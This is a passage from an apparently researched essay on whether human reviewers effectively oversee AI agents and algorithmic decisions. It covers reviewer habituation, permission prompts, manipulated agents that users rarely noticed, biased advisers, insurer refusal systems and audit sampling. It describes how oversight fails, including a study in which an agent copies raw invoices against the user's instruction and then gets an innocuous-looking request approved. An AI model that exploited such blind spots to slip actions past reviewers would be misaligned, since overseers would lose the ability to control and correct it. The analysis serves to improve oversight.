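Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes to public software projects. Their 11,429 reviews date from the first seven months of 2025. The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten stages of experience. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. (The other reviews left comments without either verdict.) Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

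Approval may have risen because reviewers became less careful or because the code improved. The agents' makers updated them during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. They still think habituation fits the evidence best. The typical code change did not get smaller, so the work had not obviously become easier. Approval also tracked the number of reviews a person had done much more closely than the date, whereas a better agent should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments.

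Better code needs fewer comments, which makes that last point less persuasive. The comparison with human-written code has a similar weakness. In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 37.8% of human changes and 30.7% of agents' changes. By June they approved agents' changes about ten percentage points more often. They had evidently not become lenient about everything, but either growing complacency about agents or improvement in the agents would explain this result.

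In *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (September 2026), Yu, Liu and Zhang reexamined the same reviews to see whether the comments had become less useful. They confirmed the rise in approval, from 30.5% in the first half of a person's reviews to 36.6% in the second, but called it small. Four measures of the comments showed no decline, including how often they referred to specific code and whether they suggested an action. The average comment stayed at about 18 words.

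So the reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those were about as specific as before. They don't seem to have stopped reading altogether, though they would have left the same record if they had approved most changes without checking them and read the rest properly. The follow-up also doesn't rule out that they commented less because the code was better. It says the cleanest test would be to count the defects that appeared after reviewers had accepted the changes, which its data did not include.

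### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People who approve fewer of an agent's actions may still supervise it by interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

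Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (human-in-the-loop) to watching the work and intervening when necessary (human-on-the-loop). That is plausible, but people who have turned off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if they were no more watchful. Another possible explanation, which Anthropic mentions, is that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

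The reasons for interrupting are also fairly mundane. In 32% of cases, users were correcting Claude or giving it technical information it lacked. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had got enough help to carry on alone. The study does not count how many interruptions stopped something dangerous, or how many dangerous actions nobody interrupted.

People can interrupt an agent only when they notice trouble. In preparatory research for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with agents, participants often decided whether to check further based on whether the result visibly worked. A failure could "snap" them back into paying attention, but a mistake that leaves the result looking fine would not.

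In its February study, Anthropic concluded that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company would benefit if legislators agreed, but its experiment six months later supports this conclusion for permission prompts. Anthropic also warned in the study that the shift may be slower or take a different form in fields where an agent's work is harder to check than software.

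### Email, travel and shopping

Independent researchers have tested supervision outside programming, and some of their results are more encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked 59.6% of the ones that went too far.

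Some of the actions they allowed were harmless. Most let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and only a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. But about a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and about a third let it read private messages.

In a second group, a model handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven excessive ones. These people blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, which suggests that fewer prompts don't automatically bring more care. However, the whole study took about eleven minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up in either group. A third group wrote their own standing rules, mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked.

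People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). A redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a kind of mistake that is harder to catch because the danger lies in earlier steps. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

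Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests involving email, documents or purchasing, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those whose screen also showed the user's original instruction and linked the request to the relevant earlier steps approved 24.2%, but they took about twice as long and rejected slightly more legitimate requests. Only twenty people used each version, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest that missing information caused much of the failure to catch unsafe requests.

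People can also do better when supervising an agent than when working alone. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, asked 22 people to use websites with manipulative features, such as boxes ticked in advance, and to watch recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing similar tasks. When supervising, they avoided ten of the sixteen kinds of manipulation more often than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, which protected them even from manipulation they hadn't noticed.

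The drawback was that participants looked mainly where the agent looked. In a shopping task, one participant said of the products the agent had not clicked, "I did not even see other ones."

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, including hiring, medical reports, email and travel, with agents that had been deliberately manipulated. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed anything unusual. Alerts that interrupted the work raised this to 25%. Technical specialists did no better than others. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious, but only 7.3% noticed a problem in it.

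These experiments measured different things, but setting them side by side helps to explain why their results are so far apart.

| Experiment | What people were doing | How often something was wrong | Share they stopped or noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approving prompts during coding | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | Approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Judging requests, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
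| Li and colleagues | Finishing a task with an agent's help | Every task | 8.6% |

People were best at catching dangerous actions when judging the agent was their main job and bad actions were common, and they did badly when they were trying to get something else done. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause, but the results fit Hossain and colleagues' expectation that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare. Violations usually are rare in daily work with a good agent, so Anthropic's design, though artificial, is probably the most realistic of the three approval tests in this respect.

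### Prompts and insurance claims

This is a strong argument against relying on a person to approve a long series of small, mostly harmless actions. For recognisably dangerous commands, an insurer would do better with a good automated reviewer than with an IT employee answering approval prompts.

These findings do not settle how well adjusters review refusals. Someone who can read a command can often see that it is dangerous, but an adjuster can't tell a wrongful refusal from a rightful one without checking the evidence. That could make adjusters worse reviewers than Anthropic's testers. But adjusters know the subject, and they can look at the photographs and phone the homeowner. A proposed refusal with reasons is also more like a plan than a prompt, and people do challenge plans, although the users who rejected Claude's plans were protecting their own projects.

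The automated reviewer's 89% does not apply to refusals either, because it measures only how often the reviewer stopped dangerous commands. Li and colleagues' hiring and medical tasks are the closest of these experiments to decisions about individuals, but they tested whether people noticed sabotage, not whether people would correct an unintentional mistake.

How much the adjuster's advantages help depends on the time available. An adjuster who has to clear three hundred refusals in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, which is enough to read the agent's summary but hardly enough to open the photographs and phone the homeowner.

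## Do people reviewing decisions about individuals correct them?

Legislators and AI companies mostly have in mind reviewers like recruiters, loan officers and doctors, who accept or reject a recommendation about one person. In the summer of 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that these professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

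### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

First, 528 members of the public acted as the applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, then played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained software to predict from an applicant's details who would do well. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

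Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well. One group worked alone, and another saw the fair version's grades. A third saw the generic version's grades after a warning that relying on them might lead to discrimination.

Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair version showed no such preference, and those who used the generic version tended to favour men. The generic version also made professionals less likely to choose Italians.

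The professionals mostly ignored both versions, although this looks like automation bias. Even when the software graded one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice even when it is good. Most participants would have earned more by following either version every time.

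These reviewers rejected many recommendations but did not remove the discrimination. They departed from the fair version to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic version more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. This is harder to solve than rubber-stamping, because more time might only help such reviewers act on their own preferences.

The experiment left out much of what a good recruiter does. Nobody met an applicant, and the professionals saw the same few details as the software, so they could not discover an unusual fact that it had missed. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants thought they could judge individual circumstances better than a machine. But they saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for guidance on when to override the software and for feedback on whether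 their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of outcomes.

### Advice that confirms a reviewer's view

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits a prejudice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it by asking people to judge teachers with the help of a prediction about each teacher's performance. In their first experiment, participants did not blindly follow a prediction that other evidence contradicted. In the second, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

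A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, reviewers can learn to resist biased advice, but these officials learned to do so only after a national scandal, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

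Dutch police officers behaved similarly with a mock system for predicting crime. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that adding an explanation did not change their trust. Such officers could correct a bad recommendation if their intuition was sound, but they could also reject a good one if their intuition was wrong.

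So in the flooded kitchen claim, the adjuster's suspicions matter as well as the time available. An adjuster who believes that homeowners often pass off old damage as new will find "gradual leak" easy to accept, while one who has just dealt with three burst pipes might open the photographs.

People deferred much more to simulated AI recommendations in a later study than in the European experiment. In 2025 researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose among similarly qualified job applicants of different races. Participants chose all groups at equal rates when they worked alone or with unbiased recommendations, but when the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The applicants' similar qualifications may explain some of the difference from the European experiment, since participants had little reason to reject a recommendation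 if either candidate would do.

### Doctors and a judge

Doctors can check a recommendation against the evidence, which the recruiters in these experiments could hardly do. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure. They diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without help. With advice from a deliberately biased AI model, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on did not prevent this drop.

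A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues used a general language model instead of a specialised tool. All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of AI training. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. The trial was small, but it is discouraging for laws that rely on competence and training, since these doctors had both.

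Both experiments used written cases, so a wrong answer could not harm a patient. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used real decisions. Researchers randomly chose whether a judge saw a risk score when deciding on bail for people who had just been arrested. Imai and colleagues found that the score did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, and that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's. A person can therefore make better decisions than an algorithm without improving when given its advice.

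### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Employers and insurers seldom run experiments on their reviewers, so evidence from systems in use comes mostly from leaked documents, investigators and lawsuits. The best-known figure concerns Cigna, one of America's largest health insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which checks whether a test or procedure is on the approved list for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a company doctor to sign.

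Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 in those two months. A former Cigna doctor described signing refusals fifty at a time: "We literally click and submit."

The documents show how many claims were refused and how quickly. The claim that doctors never opened the patients' files depends on former employees, most of them anonymous. But Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, said openly that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It told Becker's, in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, that PXDX speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. It also said that the checks happen after treatment, so they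 affect who pays but don't stop anyone getting care.

A 2014 company presentation may be more revealing than the 1.2 seconds. Cigna was considering adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that doing so would mean refusing more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It could hardly have forecast the refusals so exactly if it had expected its doctors to overturn many of them.

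This evidence doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong. Muney said the system identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and some of the tests may well have been unnecessary. But doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could not have found the patients who were exceptions. PXDX is a fixed list more than a decade old, not an AI agent. An agent could add a few plausible sentences about each patient, but a doctor signing at that speed would not have time to read them.

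The 1.2-second figure also appears in the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) of customers suing Cigna in California, but it comes from ProPublica, so it is not independent confirmation. Cigna was still contesting the case in September 2026, according to Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, 2026).

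### Poland's three profiles

The most cited example of reviewers who rarely disagree with an algorithm comes from Polish job centres. The algorithm assigned unemployed people to groups, called profiles, and clerks changed the assignment in fewer than one case in a hundred.

A clerk first entered details such as age and then interviewed the person at a computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to fit each reply into a fixed set of answers. For example, a question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. According to GISWatch, which reports on digital rights, each piece of information received a score from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's profile. Profile I contained 2% of unemployed people, profile II 65% and profile III 33%.

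Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many unemployed people out of job programmes with no right of appeal. Realistically, therefore, only the clerk could correct a mistake by the algorithm.

The clerks' low rate of changes is well documented, but we can't infer from it how often the profile was wrong. A clerk who thought that a woman with two small children belonged in profile II could have chosen a different answer about her main obstacle instead of overriding the result afterwards, and the rate would not include that change. A clerk who misunderstood her during the interview would have had little reason to question the resulting profile.

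Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government had set the rules for the data in a regulation when they belonged in a statute. The government then abandoned profiling. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the clerks' review was adequate.

### The case over nH Predict

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in November 2023, alleging that it used a program in place of doctors to end payment for stays in nursing facilities. The program, nH Predict, is used by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth to estimate how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It does this by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old whose estate leads the case, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family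 then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests. UnitedHealthcare says that nH Predict did not make decisions about admission, and the figures alone cannot prove that it did.

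The investigators also obtained minutes about a different UnitedHealthcare model, which sorted requests into those it could approve and those that staff had to review. In tests, staff handled cases faster and refused more of them. According to the minutes, the extra refusals came from "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". Staff may have reviewed the cases better or just looked harder for reasons to refuse, and someone would have to reread the cases to know which.

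The health news site STAT reported from internal documents that managers wanted clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days that the nH Predict algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Potter adds that staff who missed this target risked discipline. If so, a care coordinator who found that a patient needed another week had a good reason not to say so, and the staff's agreement with nH Predict would be weak evidence of its accuracy.

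UnitedHealth rejects this account of how it uses the program. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that Optum, the UnitedHealth business that owns naviHealth, has called the program a guide to the help a patient may need. Optum says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

No court has yet decided who is right. A judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise. The families could win without proving that nH Predict was less accurate than a doctor.

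In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how its nH Predict program works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, but not the program's source code. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

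The families want compensation for part of their premiums, arguing that they paid for a human review they did not get. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on prices it had filed with regulators, and the families object that it waited too long (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026). Under magistrate judge Elkins’s *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

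### Ninety per cent of what?

Many accounts of the lawsuit give nH Predict an error rate of 90%. That figure comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. If only 0.2% of patients appealed, as the families also allege, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among the rest could be much lower, though some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal.

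Official figures on nursing facility admissions show a similar but smaller gap. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests to private Medicare plans in June 2024. PALTmed (2026), an association for nursing home medicine, summarises the results. The 19 insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. For every 1,000 refusals, insurers reversed 171 and upheld nine, and nobody appealed the other 820.

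So at least 17% of all the refusals were overturned on a second review. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed refusals, according to a July letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). NaviHealth processed half of all the requests and refused 14% of them, while insurers refused 11% of the requests they handled themselves, the American Hospital Association reports (AHA). These figures are evidence about human review, because the insurers had told the subcommittee that a human made every final refusal. They are not evidence about nH Predict, which UnitedHealth says does not decide admissions.

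A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer was careless, because a doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal. The same would be true if the homeowner won an appeal by supplying the water company's log. But if 95% of appeals succeed, insurers should probably ask for those documents before they refuse.

### The strike on Minab

The most serious recent accusation of over-reliance on AI concerns a military target rather than an individual's claim. During the war on Iran that began in February 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence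 that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

Until it does, nobody outside can tell how much the software contributed or what the people who approved the strike had seen. If the main cause was an old record that still listed the building as military, the mistake could have happened without AI, and a careful officer reading only that record would have approved the strike.

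### Reviewers who caught mistakes

At a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software gives each report of possible abuse or neglect a risk score, and a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some of the recommendations.

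A second study of the same hotline, from 2022, compared the call workers' decisions with what the software would have decided alone. The software would have sent investigators to Black children's families more often than to white children's, with a gap of about 20 percentage points. The workers reduced the gap to 9 points. This is the opposite of what happened in the European hiring experiment, although a smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was correct.

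The call workers had an advantage over most of the reviewers described so far because they had spoken to the person making the report and could look up the family's records. The score was one more fact about a case they already knew. The claims adjuster usually knows the case only through the agent's file. An insurer could copy part of Allegheny's arrangement by having the adjuster call the homeowner before reading the agent's recommendation. This would take time and might not be enough, since the Polish clerks had also interviewed people and still rarely changed a profile.

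One of Cigna's refusals suggests that a reviewer's independence matters too. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. A doctor from an outside company then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had evidently consulted the records too, so the reviewers differed not only in their access to the evidence but also in whether they worked for Cigna.

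Van Terheyden's case is only one example, and it took seven months. He had the knowledge and patience to keep going, but Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX refusal.

### Reading an override rate

A low override rate can mean either that reviewers are careless or that the agent is accurate, as can the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. Suppose three insurers each review 1,000 proposed refusals.

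| Insurer | Wrong refusals | Refusals the adjusters overturn | Wrong refusals they catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful adjusters | 10 | 10 (1%) | 10 of 10 |
| Poor agent, careless adjusters | 200 | 10 (1%) | 10 of 200 |
| Poor agent, adjusters who guess | 200 | 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 |

The first two insurers would report the same override rate, although one sends out no wrong refusals and the other sends out 190. The third insurer's adjusters overturn the most refusals, but they do so at random, so they also pay 160 claims that the insurer should have refused. A regulator who set a minimum override rate of 5% would approve the third insurer and punish the first.

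To judge the adjusters, the insurer needs to know what share of wrong refusals they catch and what share of correct refusals they overturn. Measuring either requires someone to establish the right answer without relying on the agent's file. The insurer can't count appeals instead, because most people never appeal.

The insurer could estimate the share of errors its adjusters catch by rechecking a random sample of proposed refusals, but this gets more expensive as the agent makes fewer errors. If 1% of proposed refusals are wrong, the insurer must investigate about 10,000 to find 100 errors, and its estimate could still be off by about ten percentage points. Planting errors, as the EDPS suggests, is much cheaper. It also lets the insurer compare adjusters who see the agent's recommendation with adjusters who don't, as the Wisconsin researchers did with the judge's risk scores. If those who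 don't see it catch more of the errors, the recommendation is making the review worse.

The planted errors have to resemble the mistakes that agents make. A misspelled name or a payment with an extra zero is easy to plant but also easy to spot. To find out whether its adjusters would have helped the owner of the flooded kitchen, the insurer would have to take old claims that were decided by a document like the water company's log, remove the document, and count how many adjusters ask for it.

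## Can careful review keep pace with agents?

Suppose the claims agent makes 2,000 decisions a day, and an adjuster needs 12 minutes to review one properly, including time to look at the photographs and sometimes phone the homeowner. Reviewing every decision would take 400 hours a day, so the insurer would need 50 adjusters working eight hours each. If adjusters reviewed only the 10% of decisions that go against the customer, the work would fall to 40 hours, which five adjusters could do.

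The insurer could also keep reviewing every file but spend less time on each. At ninety seconds a file, seven people could get through all 2,000. The insurer could still say that a person had reviewed every decision, but the reviewers would catch far fewer mistakes.

### Coverage and catch rates

A simple formula gives the number of errors that survive review:

remaining errors = decisions × error rate × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate)

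The catch rate is the share of errors in the reviewed files that adjusters notice and correct. If the agent gets 2% of its 2,000 decisions wrong, it makes 40 errors a day. The catch rates below are guesses, though the lower one is not far from the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught.

| What adjusters review | Time per file | Adjusters needed | Catch rate | Errors left out of 40 |
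|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 decisions | 12 minutes | 50 | 80% | 8 |
| All 2,000 decisions | 90 seconds | 7 | 10% | 36 |
| 200 decisions | 12 minutes | 5 | 80% | 36.8 |

A rushed look at every file leaves about as many errors as a careful look at one file in ten.

The formula assumes that adjusters never overturn a correct decision and that errors are spread evenly, so that a tenth of the decisions contains a tenth of the errors. The second assumption is doubtful for insurance claims. If 20 of the 40 errors are among the 200 adverse decisions, five careful adjusters will catch 16 of those 20, leaving 24 errors overall. Only four of the 24 would be wrong decisions against a customer, provided that the 200 include every reduced payment and abandoned claim.

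Five adjusters is also optimistic, because few people can concentrate for eight hours. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, a post by the blogger behavioralengineer, describes a reviewer approving the fortieth proposal of the day at half past four. At 12 minutes each, forty files take eight hours. The post cites research in which people's ability to spot rare signals fell measurably within about fifteen minutes, or within five when the work was demanding. Those studies concern continuous monitoring, and an adjuster who opens photographs and telephones plumbers has more varied work. Still, an insurer probably won't get eight hours of careful review a day from each adjuster.

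### Approving a plan

Reviewers can save time by approving an agent's plan once instead of approving each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so people seem to engage with the plans. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, suggests letting people edit a plan before it runs, which may be more productive than only letting them approve or reject it.

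IMDA describes how the payments company Ant International is trying this. An employee tells an agent builder what the agent should achieve, and the builder drafts the steps and limits in ordinary language. Compliance officers and other specialists can read and change the draft. The builder turns the draft into code only after the user confirms it.

An insurer could write one plan for all water damage claims. The plan might require the agent to open every photograph and request the plumber's report and the water company's log before it proposes a refusal. An hour spent on that plan could improve the handling of thousands of claims, and the plan would have filled the gap in the homeowner's file.

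But the agent could follow the plan and still write "gradual leak" after looking at a split pipe. Approving the plan also doesn't help with a record that nobody thought to list. IMDA recommends building a fixed procedure into the software rather than relying on written instructions. That would at least stop the agent from skipping a step.

### Approving only the acts that matter

IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agents' work is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

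- high-stakes acts, such as final decisions in medicine or law;
- irreversible acts, such as deleting data for good, making payments or sending communications;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work;
- anything the user has chosen to check, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Sending communications is a useful item on that list. An insurer that followed it would have an adjuster approve both the refusal and the letter giving the homeowner fourteen days to find more proof. The adjuster would also have to approve many harmless letters, unless the insurer limited the checkpoint to those that set a deadline or threaten to close a claim.

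Payments are on the list too, but IMDA leaves organisations room to give full payments a lighter check than refusals.

Approving the final action can't correct a file that was wrong from the start. Hossain and colleagues also found this weakness in their experiment. The checkpoint for unusual behaviour could help, but it works only if software detects something unusual, and a plausible two-word note about a leak isn't unusual.

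### Delaying the decision

The insurer could instead have the agent propose a refusal that takes effect ten days later. The homeowner would receive the proposal with the facts behind it, including the words "gradual leak", and could send a photograph or ask to speak to someone. An adjuster who noticed six similar refusals from one street could cancel them all before they took effect.

This gives her a hearing at the right time, but a delay prevents a mistake only if somebody uses it. More people might reply to a proposal than appeal against a refusal, especially if they could reply with one phone call. It is hard to guess how many more would, and the people least able to reply would still lose.

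The insurer also has to decide what happens if nobody looks at the claim within the ten days. If the refusal then takes effect automatically, the agent has still made the decision alone. IMDA advises blocking an agent's action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. Here that would mean keeping the claim open, which protects the homeowner from a wrong refusal but leaves her waiting for an answer.

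### Judging the evidence first

Sterz and colleagues suggested that reviewers form their own view before seeing the system's answer. This counters anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The blogger behavioralengineer recommends doing this by showing reviewers the evidence first, having them record a provisional judgment, and only then revealing the AI's recommendation. This was the cheapest change in one review process that the blogger helped redesign.

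The post suggests trying the new order for a few weeks and recording how often reviewers change their minds or find something the agent missed. It concedes that a change in those figures would not prove the new order is better.

In the kitchen claim, hiding the agent's recommendation would not be enough, because an adjuster who reads "gradual leak" in the agent's note before opening the photographs already knows its conclusion. The screen would have to show the photographs and the homeowner's own words first. Working through them takes longer than reading a note, so 12 minutes may be too short for a difficult file.

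Adding a second adjuster doesn't necessarily help. The same post cites an experiment in which pairs monitoring a system without individual feedback caught fewer failures than people working alone, apparently because each relied on the other. The independent second check that the EDPS recommends would therefore work best if the second adjuster did not see the first one's answer and each got feedback on their own performance.

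Some people are also better at this work. According to behavioralengineer, a study of bail decisions found that when judges departed from an algorithm's advice, they usually did worse than the algorithm, but a smaller group of judges did better. An insurer that tracked its adjusters' performance could give its most difficult refusals to those with the best records.

### Testing the reviewers

IMDA added advice on testing human oversight to the May 2026 version of its framework, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version. It recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

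Response times can expose the worst cases, since nobody can open four photographs in three seconds. But a long response time doesn't show that an adjuster read the file, because they may have left it on the screen while making coffee. Override rates mean little unless the insurer knows how often the agent is wrong. A reviewer whose figures stand out may be the only one reading the files.

Planted errors measure the catch rate more directly, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If adjusters catch 24 out of 30, the estimate is 80%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. The insurer would need several months of planted files to tell whether a new screen or a shorter shift had changed the catch rate.

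Planting errors may also keep adjusters alert, because they know the next file could be a test. People caught more in the experiments where bad actions were common, and planting makes errors more common. So the measured rate may overstate how well an adjuster will do on returning to a queue with only one real error in a thousand files. Adjusters may also learn to recognise planted errors, and the insurer must make sure that no planted refusal reaches a customer.

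### What 299 correct files can prove

Random audits test the final decisions, whoever made them. An auditor picks closed claims at random and works out the right answer from the original evidence.

Suppose the auditor checks 299 claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance that all 299 were correct would be 0.99^299, or about 4.95%. With any higher error rate, a clean result would be even less likely. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. With 298 claims the chance would be just over 5%, so 299 is the smallest error-free sample that gives 95% confidence.

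At 12 minutes each, the audit takes about 60 hours, whether the insurer handles ten thousand claims a year or a million. That is very cheap compared with reviewing everything, but the result is easy to misread:

- **It applies to the whole group the auditor sampled.** A random 299 from all decisions would contain only about 30 adverse ones. Thirty correct refusals rule out an error rate above about 10%, not 1%. To make the stronger claim about refusals, the auditor has to sample 299 refusals.
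- **A single mistake changes the calculation.** The insurer would need a sample of 473 claims with no more than one error to support the same conclusion.
- **The auditor has to recognise errors.** One who misses half of them can only support an error rate below 2%, and one who reads the agent's summary instead of the evidence may support nothing at all.
- **It describes the past.** If the agent's maker replaces the model the next day, the insurer has to start again. IMDA says that a change of model may call for a full review.

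An error rate just below 1% would also still allow nearly 20 wrong decisions a day out of 2,000.

### Signing limits in advance

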